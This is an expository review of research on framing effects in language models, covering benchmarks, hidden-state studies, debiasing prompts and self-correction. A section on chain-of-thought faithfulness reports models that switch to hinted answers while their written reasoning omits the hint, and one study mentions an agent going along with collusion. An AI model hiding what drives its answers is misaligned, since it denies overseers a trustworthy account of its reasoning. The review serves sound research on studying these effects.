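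A clear rule may help in the same way as a computable value. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) gave o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 rules to apply and found that emotional stories did not significantly change either model's decisions. But the margins of error were about ten percentage points each way, and an emotional story adds material to a case instead of redescribing it.

The length of the reasoning is a less convincing explanation. GPT-5.1 used only about 118 tokens in Kraishan's study, but DeepSeek-R1 used around 1,600 and did no better than its conversational counterpart. Ge and colleagues limited the models' output to 1,024 tokens, so their models' reasoning was probably not much longer. Still, no model in Kraishan's study averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any story, so the results do not show what would happen with tens of thousands.

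Kraishan cites an earlier study by Knipper and colleagues in which two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, resisted framing better than other models, though they did no better on other biases. Five framing stories are too few to overturn that finding, especially given how much paraphrasing changed Chandramouli and Gernand's results.

The studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. One shows that reasoning models calculate well when a problem includes numbers, while the other shows that on less well-defined problems, reasoning did not make answers less dependent on irrelevant features. Neither directly tests whether a reasoning model would treat "200 saved" and "400 die" alike.

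Comparing reasoning models with their conversational counterparts also doesn't show what reasoning does when the weights are fixed, because the two usually have different weights. Ge and colleagues compared such pairs of open models and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning probably explained the difference between the groups. The difference could therefore come from improved weights rather than from writing out reasoning. To isolate the effect of the writing, researchers have to turn reasoning on and off in one model. Kraishan did this with GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and neither was reliably less biased with reasoning on. In the preference-reversal experiment, more reasoning helped only partly.

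A frame may affect a model even when the model's choices do not change. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a recent decision model that reports its choice and a probability for each option. On a standard problem, Jev chose the sure option in all 500 gain-frame runs and in 485 of 500 loss-frame runs. But its stated confidence fell from about 90% in the gain frame to between 16% and 25% in at least some loss-frame versions. On an edited problem, it chose the sure option all 1,000 times, yet the loss frame lowered the probability it gave the risky option by about 11 points on average. A test that counted only choices would have found almost no framing effect, though the same shift might have changed the answer on a closer decision.

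### When the right answer is known

The stories about managers have no correct answers, so a shift between frames does not show which answer is worse. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, avoided this problem by using arithmetic. Their benchmark, MathComp, has 300 pairs of short word problems about, for example, how many hours each of two people spends on home repairs. The model must say whether the second person's total is more than, less than or equal to the first's. Each pair comes with 14 prompts, most of which include the word "more", "less" or "equal". Some ask directly, for example, whether Person A spent more, and others remark that Person A often spends more.

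The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. To measure errors in one direction, they took all the cases where a given answer would be wrong and counted how often the model gave it. With one-word answers and a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrongly answered "more" in 26% of such cases, and Qwen2.5-3B did so in 93%. Models rarely answered "equal" wrongly under neutral prompts, but prompts with the word "equal" raised that error rate to as much as 94%.

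When the models reasoned step by step in free text before answering, most error rates fell below 30%, and the cue words had much less influence. Since the weights were the same in both conditions, this is better evidence for in-context correction than a comparison between two kinds of model. The cue words still had some influence, and a fixed format with separate fields for the reasoning and the answer worked less well than free text.

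Shafiei and colleagues read some of the fixed-format responses and found that models often did the arithmetic correctly but worded the answer to match the cue. If Person B had spent more and the prompt emphasized "less", a model might write that Person A spent less than Person B. This is true, but responses are scored on how Person B compares with Person A, so "less" counts as an error. Part of the measured bias therefore comes from mistakes in reporting the answer rather than in calculating it.

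The same confusion might explain an odd result for Claude Sonnet 3.7. When the cue came at the end of the prompt and the model answered in one word, it wrongly chose "more" in 58% of cases after a remark containing "less", but in only 25% after a remark containing "more". If the model was inclined to agree that Person A spent less, it would conclude that Person B spent more. This would look like a reversed effect in a test that assumes models repeat the cue word. The remarks about what Person A often does also add a misleading hint, so only the direct questions are close to pure changes of wording.

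Reasoning does not always reduce the influence of irrelevant features. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly four small models favored an option because of its position in a list. When the models had to explain their reasoning first, the estimated bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 in Ministral 3 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen3 8B, the bias reversed direction and became stronger, going from 0.31 to −1.14. Reasoning may have helped less here than in MathComp because the models were choosing between risky options rather than solving math problems with a right answer.

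Restating part of the prompt may help with some biases. Kraishan's models showed *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward it, with an average score of 0.163. An instruction to repeat every number in the prompt before answering lowered the score on all five anchoring stories. Longer reasoning had no reliable effect. But the instruction reduced the score by only 0.015 on average, about a tenth of the bias, and with five stories this could be chance (p = 0.057). It also made the models repeat only what the prompt already contained, while in a framing problem the useful sentence is missing from the prompt.

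### Whether the reasoning mentions the cue

If a model corrects a framing effect by noticing it while reasoning, the written reasoning should sometimes show this. None of these studies counted how often a model restates a gain as a loss or the reverse. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers add a hint to a question, find the cases where it changes the model's answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

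Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint gave the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. A separate model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

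These rates depend heavily on the method. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was higher, at 74.8%, probably in part because his hints were more explicit. The rate also varied by type of hint. When the hint was a claim that the models had chosen the wrong answer in a previous conversation, they acknowledged the hint's influence only 35.5% of the time.

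Users who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts showed signs of the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

A frame is harder for a model to mention than a hint, because it is part of the problem's wording rather than an extra sentence. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested a case closer to framing. They asked models for views on subjects such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, and included information about the user's own opinions. This information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the user's views. Among the answers that agreed with the user, they counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to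 tailor the answer.

All 15 models disclosed the influence of the user's views less often when they had to infer those views. The models came from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4, OLMo 3, GPT-OSS, DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2, Kimi K2.6 and Inkling families. Misunderstanding the material probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because the 11 models given a separate test each identified the user's side correctly more than 80% of the time. With more reasoning effort, the two GPT-OSS models disclosed the influence more often, but still less often when they had to infer the views. If framing works like an implicit cue, a model's written reasoning will often omit the frame even when the frame has changed the answer.

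A model can also mention a cue without correcting for it. In Young's main figures, every model that acknowledged a hint had followed it. That may sometimes have been reasonable, since a professor's opinion is some evidence about the right answer. But the figures exclude every run in which a model noticed a hint and resisted it, so they cannot show how often noticing a hint stops it from changing the answer. A better test for framing would compare the size of the effect between runs whose reasoning gives both descriptions and runs whose reasoning does not.

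### Frames inside the model

Written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reaches its answer, so some researchers look for frames in the model's hidden states, the internal numbers that VALIGN edits. *StateSwap* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared asking which option in a multiple-choice question is correct with asking which options are incorrect. Both versions have the same answer key, but Qwen-2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B did not always answer them consistently.

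The researchers added a meaningless marker token to the end of each prompt and compared its hidden states under the two instructions. The two sets of states were mixed in the early layers, clearly separate in the middle layers and less separate toward the end. The researchers then swapped the marker's middle-layer states between the two prompts, without changing any text. Among questions that a model got right under at least one instruction, the swap raised the share it got right under both by 1 to 5 points, depending on the model and the set of questions. It also raised accuracy by about 1 to 4 points.

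The rise in agreement is surprising. If the marker's state fully determined the answer, the swap would have made each prompt produce the other's answers, and agreement would have stayed the same. The models must have combined the swapped state with information from the rest of the prompt. The swap may have given them a little of both framings at once. But looking for correct options is a different task from looking for incorrect ones, so gain and loss frames may work differently.

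Other studies find that a frame can be easy to detect in a model's hidden states but hard to use to control its behavior. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), researchers could tell from the hidden states whether a prompt described a gain or loss as already realized, but pushing the states in that direction did not reliably change how much risk the model took. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) studied a Gemma model acting as an agent that could go along with collusion. Gain and loss versions of the same request produced different internal patterns. The researchers predicted that adding the "loss" pattern would make the agent go along more often, but it did not. Other changes to the hidden states did affect the decision. They concluded that the frame acted through what built up over the conversation, not through a single internal direction at the moment of choice.

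Hwang and colleagues estimated, at each layer of Qwen, which answer the model would give if it stopped there. They traced the reversals caused by slanted descriptions to the late layers, close to where the model produces its answer. The frame can therefore be detectable in the middle of a model's processing but change the decision only near the end.

These results suggest that a model can correct an answer without erasing the frame from its hidden states. A model needs some internal record of how a problem is described to detect that the description is one-sided. The Gemma study suggests that frames act mainly through accumulated text. If so, a model can try to counter a frame by adding to that text, even though it cannot copy hidden states between prompts as the researchers did.

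## What changes when the model is shown the other description

A model that has read only "400 die" may never write "200 live". Researchers can add the missing description to the context without changing the weights. To judge whether this helps, we first need to know how much a model's answers depend on the description when it sees only one.

### Advice that depends on which probability the user gives

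Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* for the kind of advice people ask chatbots for. Their benchmark, FrameBench-HPS, has 240 decisions about healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal disputes. GPT-5 drafted the scenarios, the researchers selected and edited them, and two reviewers checked that each pair of versions described the same decision. In one scenario, a user is thinking of investing $8,000 of her $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance of no such outcome. Each decision also has a neutral version, and each version is written with four probabilities of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), for a total of 2,880 prompts.

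Seven models received each prompt in a separate chat at temperature 0. They had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain", rate the risk from 1 to 5 and give a brief explanation. The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 2,153 of 6,644 cases (32.4%). Only 42 of these changes were between "yes" and "no", and the rest were to or from "uncertain".

Most changes were toward "no" under the loss wording. In 1,301 cases the model was uncertain under the gain wording and said "no" under the loss wording, and in 681 it said "yes" under the gain wording and became uncertain under the loss wording. These two shifts make up 92% of all changes. Counting only outright reversals would have given an effect of 0.6% and missed nearly all of the changes.

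Every model showed the effect, with recommendations changing in 21.6% of cases for Qwen3-VL-235B and up to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. The reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed theirs in about a third of cases. Framing hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro in Ge and colleagues' study, but that study used gambles with payoffs that a model could average, whereas a user who asks about a friend's startup gives a probability and no payoff.

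Three people also rated 140 pairs of responses without knowing which version of the prompt had produced each one. They judged that responses to the loss version presented the action as riskier (3.51 against 3.24 on a five-point scale) and gave more direct guidance (3.55 against 3.23).

Some of these changes may be defensible, because a person who tells an adviser the chance of failure may be signaling doubt, as Sher and McKenzie's argument implies. But the prompts gave no other sign of doubt, and a user may only be repeating the figure that a doctor or a website gave her.

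### Restating the probabilities and telling the model to look past them

The main test ran each prompt once, so some of the changes could have been due to chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a more conversational style and ran every prompt three times. Disagreement was 7.1% within the same frame and 34.3% across frames, so the frame accounts for about 27 percentage points.

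The researchers then tried two remedies on the same scenarios. In the first, they replaced the probability in each prompt with one sentence that gave the chance of a positive outcome and then the chance of no positive outcome. In the second, they kept the user's wording and instructed the model to identify both probabilities before giving advice, and to base its recommendation on them and the facts, whether the wording was positive or negative.

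| | Recommendation changed between frames | Extra risk under the loss wording (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational prompt, no remedy | 34.2% | 0.36 |
| Instruction to look past the frame | 22.8% | 0.15 |
| Restatement in both forms | 6.7% | −0.01 |

(The 34.2% compares each gain run with one loss run, while the 34.3% above compares it with all three.)

Restatement turned both "a 60% chance that it will" and "a 40% chance that it will not" into the same sentence, which made the gain and loss prompts identical. The answers to the two prompts could then differ only by chance, which is why 6.7% is so close to the 7.1% for repeated runs. Any model would have shown the same apparent improvement, even one that could not work out that the two original descriptions were equivalent.

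The result therefore provides little evidence about whether models can use an equivalence. It is relevant to the corollary about new chats, because software that restated every probability before the model read it would remove this framing effect from every new chat. Tversky and Kahneman described this translation into a standard form, but here the researchers did the translating.

The instruction is a better test of the models themselves, because they had to supply the missing probability. It reduced the changes by 11.4 points. If repeated runs still disagreed about 7% of the time, that is roughly two-fifths of the changes due to the frame. The instruction did more than Kraishan's, which told models to repeat the numbers in the prompt, perhaps because it asked for a number that the prompt did not contain.

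The instruction may have worked only partly because the models often failed to work out the other probability, or because they worked it out and still gave the advice that suited the original wording. Zhang and colleagues did not count how often each happened. The answer format may also have limited the instruction's effect, because it put the recommendation first and the explanation last. A model that doesn't reason before it answers would have had to give its recommendation before it could write down the second probability.

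So the gap between 22.8% and 6.7% does not measure how much better a model does when it is shown the equivalent description. Measuring that would require an intermediate condition that keeps the user's sentence and adds the missing one after it. One prompt would say "60% will, 40% will not" and the other "40% will not, 60% will". Both would contain the same facts, so any remaining difference would measure the effect of which description came first. Lawson and colleagues found such an effect in people who read two descriptions on one page.

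The order of the outcomes matters for the restated prompts too. Their standard sentence always began with the good outcome, so the models' consistent advice could still lean toward the gain frame. Rerunning the prompts with the bad outcome first would show whether it did. Zhang and colleagues also point out that advice can be bad even when it is consistent.

### When the other description comes with other facts

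Chandramouli and Gernand did leave the original wording in place while the models read more text. Before choosing, their six models could open some of seven information cards, with a limit of two, three or four. The cards covered cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who is affected, and each had a line about each option. In the outbreak problem, according to the Benefits card, the sure program saves 200 people and the gamble might save all 600. According to the Worst case card, 400 people are not saved under the sure program and the gamble will probably save no one. The cards were the same in both frames, so a model that had read "400 people will die" and opened the Benefits card had both descriptions in its context.

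Including the runs without cards, the models made 11,519 choices. The table gives the framing gap, which is the framing effect in percentage points.

| Model | No cards | Two cards | Three cards | Four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
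| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Two cards reduced the gap in every model, but only two of the 18 results with cards were clearly below 10 points, the threshold under which the researchers had decided to ignore a gap. GPT-4o-mini ended with a larger gap than it started with.

The drop from no cards to two has other possible causes. With cards, the model answered in a second turn, after choosing and reading them, instead of right after reading the problem. The cards' content also favored the sure option. In the outbreak problem, the gamble took about two weeks longer to work, had unknown side effects and exposed the whole population. The models already chose the sure option at least 83% of the time under the gain wording, which left little room for an increase. Reasons to avoid the gamble would therefore mostly raise the figure under the loss wording and close the gap, even if the models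 were as sensitive to wording as before.

The second description seems to have had little effect, judging by which cards the models opened. With two cards, GPT-4.1's share of sure choices under the loss wording rose from 38% to 89%, but it opened the Benefits card in only 12% of those runs. It nearly always picked Reliability and Worst case, and the Worst case card mostly repeats the loss description. The improvement probably came from the reasons against gambling or the extra turn.

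For GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, having both descriptions in the context was not enough to remove the gap. With four cards, it opened Benefits in 86% of runs and Worst case in 95%, so at least 81% of its contexts contained both descriptions. Its gap was still 66 points, or 58 with the paraphrased problems, which the card counts also include. Reasoning models, which the study left out, might have made better use of the cards.

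In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the remaining gap came from one prompt, the outbreak described in deaths. With cards, the models chose the sure option on that prompt in 73% and 66% of runs, respectively, and in at least 96% of runs on every other problem. The prompt closely resembles the famous disease problem, so the models may have been following a pattern from their training data. The mention of death may also have affected their choices. Or the models may not have treated the two versions as equivalent, which is the objection Jou, Shanteau and Harris raised to the original problem.

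The same study included 198 students at Penn State, who made 792 decisions. When they opened no cards or one card, they chose the sure option 69% of the time in the gain problems and 49% in the loss problems. When they opened more, there was no clear difference, with a gap of −4 points for two or three cards and 6 points for four.

The study's design cannot show whether information protected the students from framing. The students chose how many cards to open, so those who opened more may have been more careful to begin with. Every student also made the outbreak and reserve fund decisions first, framed as gains, and then the storm and wildfire decisions, framed as losses. The effect of the frame therefore can't be separated from the effects of topic and tiredness. Students opened all four cards in 54% of the gain decisions and 34% of the later loss decisions.

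### A model that writes the other description itself

In both of these studies, people wrote the second description. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, gave that job to the model. Their method uses four separate calls to a model whose weights stay fixed:

1. The model answers the question as the user asked it.
2. It rewrites the question in the opposite frame by replacing one evaluative phrase with its antonym.
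3. It reads both questions and writes a one-paragraph guideline for answering them consistently and without bias.
4. It checks its first answer against the guideline and revises the answer if necessary.

DeFrame is about social stereotypes. In one item from BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social groups, a man and a woman stay behind after a party. One version of the question is who was acting calmly and reasonably, and the other is who was acting irrationally. Nothing in the story indicates which person it was, so the right answer to both questions is "not enough information."

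Lim and colleagues define *framing disparity* as a model's bias score on positive questions minus its score on negative ones. BBQ scores range from −100 to 100, and zero means no bias toward or against the stereotype. On questions about disability, for example, Qwen2.5-7B scored −6.3 on positive questions and 27.3 on negative ones, a gap of about 34 points. DeFrame reduced the gap to 0.3. Across eight open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, DeFrame reduced framing disparity on BBQ by 92% on average, and overall bias by 93%.

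The opposite frame explains only part of the improvement. Lim and colleagues also tested four of the models with some steps left out. When they asked Qwen2.5-7B only to check its answer for bias, without a rewritten question or a guideline, the disparity on the disability questions fell to 0.3, the same as with the full method. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 12.3 to 2.1, compared with 0.2 for the full method.

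BBQ is also an easy test for this method. Under the step 3 prompt, the guideline must require a neutral answer such as "unknown" when the evidence is insufficient, and some version of "unknown" is the right answer to every BBQ question in the study. A model that gave this answer every time would score zero for both bias and disparity without comparing the two frames.

A set of 520 loaded questions is more informative about the opposite frame. It pairs questions such as "Why are males always so logical?" and "Why are females always so emotional?", and the score is the percentage of harmful responses. These are the disparities in percentage points as Lim and colleagues added steps:

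| Model | No treatment | Revision only | Revision and guideline | Full method, with the opposite question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.3 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Adding the opposite question helped all four models, though by less than a point each. In Mistral-7B, revision without the opposite question led to a larger disparity than no treatment. This is the best evidence in the study that a model benefits from writing the other description itself.

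A third set of questions involves yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an insurer should approve a claim or whether it should reject it. On these questions, DeFrame reduced the disparity in how five of the eight models treated women and men and increased it in the other three.

The method would need changes before it could handle the disease problem. Step 2 tells the model to swap a phrase for its antonym and leave everything else alone, and for open questions and yes-or-no decisions the model is also told not to change numbers. This rule turns "200 people will be saved" into "200 people will die", which is a different outcome. To get the equivalent description, "400 people will die", the model would also have to subtract 200 from 600. Similarly, some of the question pairs in the study are only loosely equivalent, since a claim that men are logical doesn't imply that women are emotional.

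DeFrame falls between Zhang and colleagues' two remedies. As with their instruction, the model writes the second description itself. But a fixed procedure makes it do so before its final answer, so it never has to decide whether another description is worth considering.

### Telling a model about its bias

Instructions take less work than a four-step procedure, but how well they work depends on the bias. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested debiasing instructions on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and compared the results with those from a condition meant to bring out the bias.

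| Family of biases | Example | Effect of the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Choosing whichever option comes first | 40.5% improvement in independence from position |
| Social | Answering an unclear question with a stereotype | 5.9% improvement in accuracy |
| Information processing | Preferring a product because of the order of the list | About 1% worse |
| Judgment | Letting an irrelevant number affect an estimate | 4.4% loss of accuracy |

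The pattern may arise because a model needs no other information to follow "ignore the order". An instruction not to let a number influence an estimate doesn't provide the right estimate, so the model may correct too much or in the wrong direction. Gain and loss framing partly resembles both cases, because the model can find the missing description with one subtraction but still has to decide which option to choose. The judgment questions covered anchoring, sunk costs, base rates and status quo preference, so the loss of accuracy on them may not carry over to framing.

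Huang and colleagues also edited the hidden states of the open models, which reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. But for judgment biases, the edits lowered Qwen's scores on tests of general ability by up to 19 points.

Naming the bias in a prompt can even produce it. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave the disease problem to gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. When given the problem as a routine task, the model took the sure option almost every time under both wordings, a framing effect of 2 points. When told that the task came from a study of framing, it took the sure option 99% of the time under the gain wording and 38% under the loss wording, an effect of 62 points.

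Naming the study raised the effect even more on an invented problem about a logistics failure, from 2 points to 79, so the model was probably not just repeating the famous percentages. It may have learned how people behave in framing studies and acted accordingly. Something similar happened in a version of a well-known conformity experiment, in which other participants give an obviously wrong answer. Once the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B often stated the right answer and then went along with the group.

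Bose tested framing in one model, with one familiar problem and one invented problem. The 2-point result is also weaker evidence of resistance to framing than it appears, because the model nearly always took the sure option, which left little room for a frame to change its answers. The large effects are harder to dismiss. They suggest that a model can recognize a framing problem and know a great deal about framing without using that knowledge to correct its answer.

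### Both descriptions in one chat

No published experiment appears to give a model both frames in one chat and vary which comes first. The closest is in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), which uses a pair of problems from Kahneman and Tversky. In the first, the chooser receives $1,000 and picks between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, the chooser receives $2,000 and picks between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both problems offer a choice between a certain total of $1,500 and an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first and gamble in the second.

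Bini and colleagues put both problems in a single prompt and ran it 100 times on each of 12 models from 2023 and 2024. This pair was one of six questions about preferences. The four most capable models each mostly gave the irrational answer typical of people on three to five of the six. Telling the models to act as rational investors helped a little, but adding useful information to that instruction did not make it effective.

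However, the prompt also included an instruction to treat each scenario as completely separate from the other. A model could therefore have detected the match and still given inconsistent answers because it was following that instruction. The instruction makes sense for a comparison with the original human studies, but it makes the experiment a poor test of whether a model will reconcile its answers when the prompt allows it.

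Matching answers in such a test would need careful interpretation too, because models are influenced by what they have already said. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this influence in 22 open models with between 0.5 and 73 billion weights. He asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport, and wrote either "Yes" or "No" into the chat as the model's answer. He then asked a different question about the same subject, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby. If $\ell$ is the log-odds that the model answers yes to the later question, the influence of the earlier answer is

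$$\kappa = \ell(\text{after "Yes"}) - \ell(\text{after "No"}).$$

The earlier answer shifted the later one even though the questions were different and nothing in the chat asked for consistency. For some pairs of questions $\kappa$ was negative, so a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely. A model's earlier answer could therefore make it look consistent across frames when it hasn't detected that they are equivalent, or inconsistent when it would otherwise have given the same answer to both.

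Researchers could adapt this method to a test with both frames. They would give the model the "saved" version, write either "the sure option" or "the gamble" into the chat as its answer, and then give it the "die" version. In other chats they would start with "die". They would also include the mismatched pair, "200 saved" and "300 die", as a control. The results would distinguish between three explanations:

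| Effect of the planted answer on the model's next choice | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| About as strong for the mismatched problem as for the equivalent one | The model is following its own earlier words |
| Clearly stronger for the equivalent problem | The model has noticed the match and is making its answers agree |
| Little or none, with the same choice whichever frame comes first | The model has reached an answer that doesn't depend on the frame |

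A model with the middle result would do about as well as the more thoughtful Princeton students. The last result would need to be checked against chats that show only one description, because a model that always takes the sure option would produce it without detecting that the two descriptions are equivalent.

With open models, researchers could also try to remove the influence of an earlier answer directly. Armstrong found that this influence depends mostly on a single direction in a model's hidden states, and that removing the direction left at most 17% of the influence in any of the 22 models. If a model still gave matching answers to the two disease problems after this edit, it would be much harder to attribute them to its earlier words. But Armstrong's models gave one-word answers with reasoning turned off, so researchers would first have to check whether the edit works on a model that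 reasons before it chooses.

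## Revising an answer already given

Someone who asks a model about a plan that will leave 400 people dead usually gets a recommendation before anyone mentions the 200 survivors. If the survivors come up later in the chat, correcting the framing effect means revising an answer already in the context. DeFrame makes a model do this as one step of a fixed procedure. Most other research on revision uses math problems and factual questions, where researchers can easily tell whether a revised answer is better.

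### Rechecking without help

In *unaided self-correction*, which the papers call intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its earlier answer with no new facts, tools or hints. Early results were poor. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), models answered a question, reviewed the answer and then answered again. On grade-school math, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

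Some earlier studies reported gains from revision, but they used the answer key to stop revising as soon as the model was right. With that help, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the common-sense questions. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models' basic problem was judging whether their own reasoning was correct.

Suppose a model starts with accuracy $a$, and rechecking fixes a share $f$ of its wrong answers and breaks a share $b$ of its right ones. Its new accuracy is

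$$a + f(1-a) - b\,a,$$

which is an improvement only if $a < f/(f+b)$. An accurate model has few errors to fix and many right answers to lose, so rechecking can hurt it even if it fixes errors at a higher rate than it makes them.

More recent results depend heavily on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on several kinds of problem. In one kind, the model had to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. A solution can be very hard to find, but checking one only takes substituting the values. Another kind was a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions. The rates below follow from their counts of changed answers:

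| Model | Logic: wrong answers fixed | Logic: right answers broken | Multiple choice: wrong answers fixed | Multiple choice: right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 12% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | 11% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 1% | 27% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 0% | 25% | 3% |

Rechecking clearly works when the model can check the answer. Gemini 3 Pro fixed 100% of its errors on the logic problems, but it got only 3% of the problems wrong at first, so that figure covers few cases. On the multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed a fifth of its errors but ended slightly less accurate than it began.

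Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate about 23 types of reasoning problem for how easily a solver could verify an answer. Types with higher ratings tended to show larger gains, with a rank correlation of 0.65. However, revision also gives a model extra time on the problem, and the study did not compare it with using that time for a fresh attempt.

### Detecting, locating and fixing an error

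A model might fail to correct an answer because it doesn't notice an error, can't find where the reasoning went wrong, or can't do better on a second try. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) measured these abilities separately on 500 math problems, using three older models. Each model had to say whether each wrong solution contained an error. In separate trials, it had to correct the solution, either with no hint or with its own guess about which step was wrong.

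| Model | Wrong solutions | Detected | Fixed without a hint | Fixed with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |

Claude 3 Haiku fixed more errors than it detected, presumably because solving a problem again can produce the right answer even if the model never noticed a mistake. The detection rates are hard to interpret because Li tested only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

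DeepSeek-Chat made the fewest errors and fixed the smallest share of them without a hint. Li proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misunderstanding the problem, while weaker models make more calculation errors. The idea is plausible, but DeepSeek made only 5 corrections in 30 attempts, and the margin of error for its rate includes the other two models' rates. Stav and colleagues' results give the idea mixed support. On reasoning problems with open answers, Gemini 3 Pro fixed 9% of its errors, while the weaker models fixed 14% to 24% of theirs. On the multiple-choice questions, it fixed a larger share than three of the other four models.

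Li also reports that hints hurt every model, although DeepSeek did better with them. The hints were the models' own guesses, and a wrong guess could easily mislead. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tried to make the guesses better by changing how the model writes its reasoning:

1. The model writes one step at a time, and each step makes a single observation, calculation or deduction.
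2. The model judges whether its final answer is correct.
3. If it thinks the answer is wrong, it looks for the first faulty step.
4. The software removes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there.

The researchers tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion weights on math, science and common-sense questions. When they used the answer key for the second step, the method produced gains of 15% to 31%, depending on the model. Restarting from error-free reasoning was 2.7 times as likely to succeed as restarting from reasoning that still contained an error.

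When the models had to judge their own answers, they corrected 10.8% of the wrong ones and changed 3.9% of the right ones to wrong ones. At those rates, a model that starts at 50% accuracy gains about 3.5 points, one that starts at 90% loses about 2.4, and the break-even point is about 73%. These rates are averages over different models, so any particular model may behave differently. The models also became worse at recognizing right answers over successive rounds. Samanta and colleagues conclude that judging the answer is still the bottleneck.

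Going back to the last sound step would not remove a frame, because the frame is in the user's prompt, which the software keeps. The method in *Beyond Output Critique* (Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing the frame. Before revising, the model rewrites the task as an abstract template that lists its variables, constraints and goal. In a game where players make 24 from four numbers, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 39% to 88%, while a standard method of criticizing the answer lowered it to 26%. The gains were smaller for stronger models. Over five tasks, o3-mini's average rose from 73% to 78%, while four methods based on criticism all lowered it.

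A template for the disease problem could list both survivors and deaths for each program. But nobody told these models which facts to list, and a model given a description that mentions only deaths might write a template that lists only deaths.

### Errors in the model's own words

Some failures to revise have little to do with knowledge. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and counted how often the model still reached the right answer. He defines the *blind spot* as

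$$1 - \frac{\text{success rate when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{success rate when the error is in the user's message}}.$$

A model that recovers from 80% of a user's errors but only 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%, which is the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Some would correct a user who wrote that one plus one is three, but let the same statement stand in their own reply.

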